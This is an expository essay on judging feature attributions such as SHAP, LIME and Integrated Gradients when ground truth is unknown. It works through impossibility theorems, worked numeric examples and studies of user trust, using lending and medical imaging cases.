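# Telling Successful Feature Attributions from Failed Ones When Ground Truth Is Unknown

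## What is a feature attribution, and what would make one correct?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each input mattered to one output. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, an attribution may give the applicant's income a large number and the length of employment a small one. When a hospital's model flags an X-ray, the attribution usually appears as a heat map, with bright patches over the pixels that have large numbers. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods often disagree about the same prediction. The field has not settled which numbers would be right, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call a consensus on what makes an explanation "correct" elusive.

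For this purpose, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The features $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ are the parts into which the analyst divides the input, such as the fields of a form, the words of a text or the pixels of an image. Many methods also need to compare $x$ with a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend this requirement by arguing that people blame something for an outcome by imagining what would have happened without it. Most models can't take an input with a piece missing, so the analyst has to choose something to represent absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices, including a vector of zeros, the population average and samples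 from the training data. For images, a black picture often serves as the baseline.

### How four methods get their numbers

The gradient is the simplest method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that outputs a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score, which measure how fast the score changes when one pixel changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes them all, with no baseline. But a derivative describes the network's behavior only very close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and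 stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$.

Integrated Gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input, takes the gradient at points along the way, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

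The flat-topped function has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and a slope of 0 between 1 and 2, so its average slope from 0 to 2 is ½. Multiplying ½ by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In practice the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It begins with the model's average output on the baseline, when no feature has its actual value yet. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in expected output that its arrival brings. Since the credit can depend on who arrived earlier, SHAP averages over every possible order:

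$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when it has the actual values of only the features in $S$, and the fraction in front is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before $j$. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software usually samples them.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduce LIME, which explains a prediction without access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching features off at random (deleting words from a text, greying out patches of an image) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of at most $K$ features to the model's outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attribution. The aim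 is local fidelity, meaning that the simple model should match the complicated one near this input. The paper warns that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

Two properties distinguish these methods. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties (the latter under mild smoothness conditions), while the gradient and LIME are not complete in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with both properties can be no better than guessing at some questions about a model, even though both properties seem desirable.

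### A model with a plain answer

The model $f = 2a + 3b$ has an output of 5 at $a = 1$, $b = 1$, and an output of 0 at a baseline of 0 for both features. The gradient is 2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. Integrated Gradients also gives 2 and 3, because the gradient is constant and each feature is a distance of 1 from its baseline. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The output goes from 0 to 2 to 5 if $a$ is added first, and from 0 to 3 to 5 if $b$ is added first, so $a$ contributes 2 and $b$ contributes 3 in both orders. LIME's altered copies of the input have outputs of 0, 2, 3 and 5, which coefficients of 2 and 3 fit exactly, as long as LIME keeps both features and does not shrink the coefficients.

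Nobody needs to argue about whether these numbers are right, because they answer any sensible question about the model. Raising $a$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. Setting $b$ to 0 lowers it by 3. The gradient, though, matches the others only because each input happens to be 1, and doubling $a$ pulls them apart:

| Method (baseline 0) | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | $a = 2$, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
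| Integrated Gradients | 2, 3 | 4, 3 |
| SHAP | 2, 3 | 4, 3 |
| LIME, switching features on and off | 2, 3 | 4, 3 |

The gradient is a rate, and the other attributions are amounts. Both are true of the model, and a reader who knows which one they have can convert between them. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that on linear models with a zero baseline, several methods, including Integrated Gradients, reduce to the coefficient times the input value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed more generally that on a linear model, every method that is complete, respects sums of models, and gives zero to features that never affect the output must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this agreement to check its code, since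 any mismatch on a linear model has to be a bug. On the small non-linear network in the same paper, the methods give different results.

The baseline matters even in the linear case. If the analyst had chosen $a = 1$, $b = 1$ as the baseline, say because those are the average values, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would give 0 to both features. The model would still use both features, and the zeros would mean only that this applicant does not differ from the baseline.

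When features interact, there is no longer an obvious answer, and attributions can differ without any arithmetical error. Sarpong and Commey use $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives ½ to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. The gradient gives 1 to each.

Fixing the baseline doesn't settle which attribution is correct either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the Shapley value gives each feature ½, and they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. The choice is less subjective when the question is specific. Raising $x_2$ a little would not raise the output, which fits the 0 that Integrated Gradients assigns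 to it. But removing $x_2$ by setting it to 0 would lower the output to 0, so for that question the same attribution is misleading, while the Shapley value's ½ at least shows that $x_2$ matters.

### What "ground truth" can mean

Judging whether an attribution is correct requires something to compare it with, and the literature uses "ground truth" to mean three different things. A model that detects pneumonia in X-rays might learn to rely on a tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its images, because most of the sick patients in the training data came from that hospital.

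One possible ground truth is whatever determines the label in the world, here the state of the lungs. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its synthetic images contain a T-shaped or an L-shaped block, and a pixel counts as important if it has a statistical relationship with the label across the dataset. This standard doesn't depend on which model is being explained.

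Another is the set of features that the model uses, which for the X-ray model is the tag. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the two and argue that an explanation should describe how the model reaches its prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. They measure a component's importance by how much the model's output drops when they remove it. This is hard to do cleanly on natural data, because removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

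SHAP values depend on whether they are meant to describe the data or the model. Suppose a model computes $2a$ and ignores $b$, but in the data $b$ always equals $a$, and both average 0. At $a = b = 1$, SHAP needs an expected output for the case where $b$ is known and $a$ is not. If it infers $a$ from $b$, the expected output is 2, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1. If it draws $a$ from the baseline without regard to $b$, $a$ gets 2 and $b$ gets 0. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither choice is best in general, and compares credit risk modelling with biological discovery. A rejected applicant wants to know which features the lender's model uses, while a biologist may well care about a gene that varies with the disease even if the model used a correlated gene instead. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by inferring unknown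 features from known ones, but according to Bilodeau and colleagues the most common software draws them from the baseline.

The remaining candidate is the answer to an end-task, a specific question that someone wants the attribution to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues study two end-tasks. In recourse, the question is whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome, for instance whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan. In spurious-feature detection, the question is whether the output responds to something the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The answers to these questions do not depend on any theory of attribution. For recourse, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of an input, shifted one feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and compared the model's average output on the raised copies with its average on the lowered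 copies.

From here on, ground truth means facts about the model, namely which features it uses and the answer to a stated end-task. It doesn't include what determines the label in the world, so an attribution can be correct even if the model has learned nonsense. The answer to an end-task is more precisely defined than "the features the model uses", which can be interpreted in different ways. In the smaller-of-two-inputs example, $x_2$ counts as unused under one test and necessary under another.

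### Faithful, plausible and failed attributions

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the two must be kept separate, and gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, because the legal decision rests on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

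An attribution's plausibility doesn't establish whether it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking cases and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real example of the opposite. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation looked absurd, but the training data supported it. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An analyst who rejected implausible attributions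 would have discarded the one that exposed the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information by definition, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and researchers should ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

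Whether an attribution fails therefore depends on its purpose. It fails if it leads its user to a false conclusion about the model on the question it was used to answer. The gradient of 0 at $x = 2$ on the flat-topped function succeeds if the user wants to know whether a small change to $x$ would change the output, but fails if the user concludes that $x$ played no part in raising the output from its baseline level. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a clinician who relies on an unfaithful explanation may accept a diagnosis on the wrong grounds, and that a developer looking for the cause of an error may fix the wrong thing.

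### The deployed model

Suppose a lender scores every loan application with a trained credit model. It stores each applicant's form, score and decision, and later learns which accepted borrowers repaid. Repayment shows whether the scores were accurate, but not whether a given score came from income or postcode. The lender has every weight in the network and could print each multiplication behind a refusal, but no line of the printout would show how much income counted.

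People who use attributions ordinarily don't know what the correct one would be. According to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), the ground-truth explanation is ill-defined on real data, since nobody knows beforehand what the trained network relies on, and it may rely on shortcuts that no person would think of. Researchers can build test beds with known answers, but a deployed credit model has no such answer. Because the decision process is not directly observable, researchers usually judge faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

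An odd result is therefore hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of mixed up artefacts from altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. The same large SHAP value for an applicant's postcode could mean that the lender's model discriminates by neighbourhood, or that the model is sound and the attribution is wrong.

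## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

A large SHAP value for an applicant's postcode can mislead a lender even if the software computes it exactly. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, show why this can happen with any complete and linear method. Other researchers have proved limits on advice to rejected applicants, on local approximations and on rankings of correlated features. Each result holds under its own conditions, and a theorem about a class of models may not establish anything about the particular model a bank uses.

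### Using an attribution as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would lower an applicant's predicted probability of default. The two hypotheses are that the answer is yes and that it is no, and each contains the models the lender might have trained for which it is true. The user answers by applying a rule to the attribution, for instance "answer yes if income has a negative attribution". The theorem covers any rule, whatever its threshold, even if it combines the attributions of all the features or involves a coin toss.

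Two rates describe how good a rule is. Sensitivity is the rate at which it answers yes when the model has the behaviour, and specificity is the rate at which it answers no when the model lacks it. Each rate is the worst one over all the models in question. Someone who never looks at the attribution and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Whatever the odds, a guesser's two rates add up to 1, so a rule beats guessing only if its rates add up to more than that. For every complete and linear method, and for every rule, the theorem gives

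$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

So if a rule detects the behaviour at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, its specificity can't exceed 10%.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough that the shape of a model's response near the input does not limit its shape farther away. Curves made of a few straight pieces meet this condition, and neural networks meet it easily. Second, the baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A vector of zeros usually lies outside it, as does most of the training data.

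### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Three models, each with a single feature, are enough to show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is $x = 1$. Model A is $f = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Model C falls from 0 to −2 at $x = 0.5$, then rises to 0 at $x = 1$. Beyond $x = 1$, each model continues in the same direction.

| Model | Output at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Attribution at $x = 1$ | Change in output if $x$ rises to 1.1 |
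|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0, −2, 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients must agree. For Model B, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and a slope of −2 over the second half, which gives 1. An applicant who raises $x$ does better under Model A and worse under Model B, but both attributions are 1, so no threshold on the attribution can separate the two models. Model C's attribution is zero, which suggests that the feature is irrelevant, yet Model C responds more strongly to a small change in $x$ than Model A or Model B does.

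The general proof uses the same freedom to bend the curve. For any behaviour near the input and any number $v$, we can leave the curve unchanged near the input and bend it elsewhere until its average output on the baseline equals $f(x) - v$. By completeness, the attribution is then $v$. For example, to build a model that rises steeply at $x = 1$ but has an attribution of −3, we can set the curve's height at the baseline to $f(1) + 3$ and join that point to the steep part with straight lines.

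Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Among the models in a rich class are those that add up one function per feature, $f = f_1(x_1) + \cdots + f_d(x_d)$. On these, linearity gives each feature the attribution that its own function would get alone, and completeness fixes that number:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where the average runs over the baseline. The right-hand side contains one output and one average. The slope of $f_j$ at $x_j$ does not appear in it, and neither does anything about the method, such as the path that Integrated Gradients follows or the subsets that SHAP samples. The theorem therefore applies equally to complete and linear methods that nobody has invented yet.

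The inequality takes one more step. A model that has the behaviour and a model that lacks it can both be modified, while preserving that difference, until their attributions match for every feature. Any rule then gets the same input for both models, so it answers yes with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

The same reasoning applies to spurious features. To learn whether a classifier responds to a watermark, an analyst needs to know whether the model is flat near the image. The flat-topped function has an attribution of 1 at $x = 2$, where small changes to the input don't affect its output, while Model C has an attribution of 0 even though small changes do affect its output.

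### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

A worst-case theorem could rest on unusual models that no one would ever train. Randomly drawn curves are a fairer test because no one has deliberately shaped them, and a short calculation gives the error rate for one simple kind.

Suppose a feature has a baseline of 0 and an input above it, and the model's output between the two follows two straight pieces of equal length. The slope of each piece is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on 0. The attribution depends on the sum of the two slopes, but the effect of a small change to the input depends only on the slope of the piece next to it. The sum and that last slope have opposite signs one time in four. The rate is about 30% with three pieces and about 40% with ten, because the last piece makes up a smaller share of the sum. As the number of pieces grows, the rate approaches one half,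 and the sign of the attribution becomes no better than chance at predicting the direction of a small change's effect. A real network's slopes are not independent draws, so these rates don't show how often attributions fail on a particular model.

Evidence about trained networks has to come from experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues report that their impossibility result applies to neural networks on real data, so the problem is not limited to functions constructed to make SHAP fail.

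The experiments support the claim that, on networks like these, a SHAP value is poor evidence about what a modest change to one feature would do. This claim is narrower than the theorem's title might suggest. The experiments do not test whether SHAP values are useful for other purposes, such as describing how the features share the difference between the applicant's score and the average. The paper also finds that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can answer questions about feature changes better than SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

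### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour near the input determines their behaviour elsewhere. For $2a + 3b$, a positive attribution for $a$ at an above-baseline value means that raising $a$ raises the output. The theorem also does not cover the version of SHAP that infers unknown features from known ones. This version can credit a feature that the model ignores, so it is not linear in the sense the theorem requires. That does not make it a better method, since crediting an ignored feature also misleads an applicant.

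The impossibility results do not apply to the gradient because it is not complete. In the three models above, the gradients at $x = 1$ are 1, −2 and 4, and each gives the right answer for a small enough change in $x$. How small depends on how quickly the slope can change. If it can change by at most $L$ for each unit of $x$, a positive gradient $g$ is guaranteed to predict the right direction for any increase smaller than $2g/L$. With a gradient of 1 and $L = 10$, an applicant can rely on the gradient for increases below 0.2. Without a limit on $L$, the gradient does not guarantee the right direction for any fixed increase, however small.

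Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion without choosing an end-task. They imagine a user who knows that a model belongs to some class, such as all differentiable functions, and then learns its prediction at one input. The prediction rules out every function in the class with a different output there, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex class than before, where complexity is how well the functions in a class can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity). An explanation that rules out a few functions without making the class less complex is therefore not informative.

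By this standard, the gradient is not informative about differentiable functions in general. If a user learns that the slope at $x = 1$ is −2, the function may have almost any value at 1.001. SHAP is also not informative in general about decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Both become informative once the class is simple enough, which means low slope and curvature for gradients and shallow trees for SHAP. Günther and colleagues also prove that a gradient can become informative without any assumption about the model if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

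Their definition counts any reduction in the class's complexity as informative. Calling an explanation uninformative is therefore a severe verdict, because it means the class is exactly as flexible as it was before. But an explanation that counts as informative may still be too weak to answer the question a borrower cares about. The result concerns tabular data, and it shows that users need information about the model as well as the attribution. A lender can't tell from a gradient whether its network has low curvature, so it has to learn this from how it built the model or from separate tests.

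### Limits that do not depend on completeness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a limit that holds for every attribution method, whether or not it satisfies completeness. This includes LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and methods that nobody has built. They consider a person who can change their features by at most a distance $\delta$ and wants to improve the model's decision by at least some amount $\tau$. An attribution provides recourse if it points in one of the directions that would achieve this, whenever such a direction exists. An attribution method is robust if a tiny change in the person's features never makes the attribution jump. The theorem states that for any reasonable way of measuring the improvement, there is a continuous model for which no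 method has both properties.

The conflict arises even for $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a person can move by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. At $x = -3$ only moving left works, at $x = 3$ only moving right works, and between −0.75 and 0.75 both do. An attribution whose sign tells the person which way to move must therefore be negative on the far left and positive on the far right. If it is also continuous, it must be 0 somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75, where it gives no direction even though either would work. SmoothGrad's attribution for this function is $2x$, which is 0 at $x = 0$.

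Their practical example comes from van Erven's trouble with a photograph for a Dutch railway card. The model measures contrast as the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background, and rejects pictures whose contrast is too low. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all assigned 0 to every pixel, although darkening the background would have solved the problem. LIME, given the person and the background as two regions, assigned a large positive value to every pixel, which suggests brightening the whole picture, but that would not change the contrast.

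The conditions of the theorem are mild. The person must not already be satisfied, the goal must be possible for some outputs of the model, and the feature space must have enough room to build the counterexample. Some models allow both recourse and robustness. In a classifier, if the accepted inputs form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), an attribution that points to the nearest accepted input provides recourse and changes continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a quadratic feature can break it. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, and suggest that a method could return every useful direction instead of one. Their result also makes opposite advice to two nearly identical applicants weaker evidence of a failed attribution, since both pieces of advice may be correct.

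Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that no single attribution method is best for everything. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that fits a weighted sum), each fit a simple function $g$ to the model $f$ over some neighbourhood of altered inputs. The methods differ in which alterations they use and in how they measure the fit. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, Integrated Gradients shrinks the input towards zero by a random factor, and LIME switches features off. Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps from image networks, falls outside this scheme.

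Their theorem measures how far the model is from the class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple functions:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x).$$

Here $\ell$ is the error of $g$ at the input $x$, so $d$ is the largest error that the best simple function makes. An explanation has an error of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood, however well it fits in its own.

For Model B, let $\mathcal{G}$ be all straight lines on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the error be the largest gap between the line and the model's curve. The line $3 - 2x$ matches the model exactly just below $x = 1$, but at $x = 0$ it predicts 3 where the model returns 0. The line $y = x$, which corresponds to the attribution of 1, matches the model at both ends but is off by 1.5 in the middle. The best line is $x + 0.75$, which is off by 0.75 at both ends and in the middle, so $d = 0.75$.

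The proof is short, because $d$ is by definition the error that no simple function can avoid. The theorem does not show that any user cares about the neighbourhood where an explanation fails, and if the model itself belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, then $d = 0$ and the theorem rules nothing out. Its practical lesson is to choose the neighbourhood first. Han and colleagues argue that asking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile, and that once the neighbourhood is fixed, the best explanation is the one that fits the model most closely there. Even then, a linear explanation can fit badly if the model bends sharply inside that neighbourhood.

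### Correlated features and retrained models

When lenders and hospitals retrain their models, the ranking of features may change. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of these changes are unavoidable. They consider three desired properties of rankings by overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP values. A ranking is faithful if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's own attributions do. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to the completeness of attributions that sum to the output.

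The theorem assumes that for two correlated features, training can produce one model that ranks $j$ above $k$ and another that ranks $k$ above $j$. Suppose a complete and stable ranking puts $j$ first. It must then put $j$ first for the second model too, where a faithful ranking would put $k$ first. Starting from $k$ leads to the same contradiction, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and this core result needs no axioms beyond the assumption about opposite rankings. The more detailed formulas, which predict how lopsided the attributions become, depend on further axioms about how boosted decision trees divide their splits between features. Writing the proofs for Lean exposed two contradictions in the original version of those axioms.

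How often the assumption holds has to be measured, because correlation alone does not guarantee it. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a standard dataset of breast tumours, changing only the random seed. Worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and pairs of models disagreed about which was more important 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time, because one clearly matters more than the other. On a dataset of real loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair had an unstable order. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order was unstable across 20 retrained models. In a simulated lending pipeline with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the rejected applicants would have received a different top reason for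 rejection from at least one of 25 models trained on the same data.

They propose averaging the importance scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. This makes the ranking stable but no longer complete. It is a sensible way to report which features matter to a training procedure. But when a single model has refused an applicant, the average includes models that took no part in the decision.

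The theorem does not apply to a single model with a fixed seed, which gives the same ranking every time. It also does not test the attributions themselves, because it uses the numbers from SHAP or another method as ground truth and defines a faithful ranking as one that agrees with them. If a SHAP value misleads a user about the effect of a higher income, a ranking that agrees with it will mislead them too.

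## Why does a failed attribution look like a successful one?

A SHAP value can mislead a lender about the effect of a higher income and still look normal, unlike a thermometer that reads 70°C in a cool room. Nothing that happens afterwards contradicts the value, so the lender never learns how often the method misleads.

### The numbers look the same either way

A failed attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients has the same form as a successful one and also adds up to the correct total, because completeness holds whether or not the user can answer their question from the attributions. The attribution of 1 in the previous section fits both Model A, where raising $x$ helps the applicant, and Model B, where it hurts.

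The list also omits what its numbers measure. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures to choices that the analyst made but did not report, such as the baseline. Without this information, a reader may take a zero to mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues describe clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That may have been true, but a value near zero cannot establish it.

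A strange-looking attribution does not prove that the attribution method failed either, because the model itself may be at fault. To rule that out, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network takes a molecule, represented as atoms joined by bonds, and detects one known fragment of it. They built each network in two versions, one whose final step takes the largest value over all the atoms and one whose final step combines the atoms by multiplication. Both versions classified millions of molecules without error.

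With the multiplying step, Integrated Gradients ranked the fragment's atoms above all the others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks, but with the largest-value step it did so for only one. A chemist who checked the networks' yes-or-no answers would have found no errors in either version, and so no reason to trust one heat map less than the other. Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that failures are equally common in trained networks, which have a different structure from their hand-built ones.

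People using a bad explanation may not feel that anything is wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a heat map marking the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used to sort each curve into one of two classes. The AI's answer depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve was a peak or a valley. For some participants the heat map covered exactly that stretch, and for others the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice rounds, participants had to predict the AI's answers.

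| Share of heat map in the right place | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Share who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

The participants with worse heat maps were less confident, so they partly noticed the errors. But roughly two in five of them still thought they understood the AI, although nobody in the 70% and 55% groups predicted more than three quarters of its answers. Within those groups, people's ratings of the explanations had little to do with how well they predicted. During practice, participants saw the AI's actual answer after every round, so they could check whether their prediction was right, but not whether the heat map was. The task was deliberately artificial, and a radiologist might notice a misplaced heat map that someone unfamiliar with the data would miss, but a lender looking at a column of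 SHAP values is more like the participants.

### No later event marks an attribution

A lender can find out whether its credit model predicts well by comparing the predictions with what later happens. If the model predicts that 5% of 10,000 borrowers will default and 900 do, the lender knows something is wrong and can recalibrate or replace the model. Bank supervisors expect this kind of comparison, which the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies, calls "outcomes analysis". The guidance mentions interpretability measures only as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound. It describes no outcome against which a bank could check the interpretability measures themselves.

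Repayment can confirm or contradict a lender's credit score, but nothing in the normal course of business does the same for the score's attribution. The lender can record each prediction, its attribution and whether the borrower repaid, but it has no correct attribution to record for comparison. The US standards agency NIST (2021) made "explanation accuracy" one of its four principles for explainable AI, meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. A lender that accepts this principle still can't tell from its records whether it complies.

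Some events partly test an attribution. A rejected applicant might follow the advice it implies, raise their income and apply again. A second rejection would be evidence that the advice was bad. But by then the applicant's age, debts and credit history have changed too, and the lender may have retrained the model. Most rejected applicants never return to the same lender, and an applicant who follows the advice tests only that advice, not the rest of the attribution.

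Automatic monitoring can test for failures that no event reveals. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) proposes a test that runs on live decisions. It resets each of the features with the largest attributions to a baseline value, measures how much the prediction changes, and compares how the changes and the attributions rank the features. It raises an alarm when the rankings match poorly and resetting the top feature barely affects the prediction. This would catch a large attribution for a feature that the model doesn't use.

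The test would not separate Model A from Model B, because resetting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both. If a model only adds up single-feature functions and the baseline is a single input, a complete and linear attribution equals the change in output from resetting the feature. The attribution therefore always passes the test, however the model responds to a small raise in income. So the error rate a lender gets from this monitor is the rate at which attributions disagree with the test.

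### What a flag is worth

Doctors interpret a positive blood test by knowing how often the test is positive in sick people and in healthy people. To interpret an attribution the same way, a user needs its hit rate (sensitivity) and its false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity).

Suppose that 10% of models for reading X-rays rely on a watermark, and that a hospital uses an attribution method to check its own model. The method flags the model if the pixels of the watermark have a large attribution. If $\pi$ is the share of models that rely on the watermark, $h$ the hit rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged model relies on the watermark is

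$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 use the watermark and 900 do not. A method with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate flags 80 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, so 80 of its 260 flags are correct. A flag therefore raises the probability that a model uses the watermark from 10% to about 31%. A method with a 50% hit rate and a 50% false alarm rate flags 50 of the 100 and 450 of the 900, so its flags leave the probability at 10%.

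| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags among 1,000 models | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 260 | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 10% |
| 26% | 26% | 260 | 10% |

The hospital sees the same red patch over the watermark whichever of the three methods it has. If it has the 80% method, it should investigate the model further, since nearly a third of flagged models have the problem. If it has one of the others, the flag is no evidence of the problem. Counting flags would not help the hospital work out which method it has, because the 80% method and the 26% method both flag 260 models in every 1,000.

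If the hospital thought it was equally likely to have the 80% method or the 50% method, the probability that a flagged model is faulty would be about 17%. A flag would also make it more likely that the hospital has the useless 50% method, which raises flags almost twice as often. But the hospital has no data to support equal odds, and the probability ranges from 10% to 31% depending on the odds it assumes. It would fall below 10% if the method flagged sound models more often than faulty ones.

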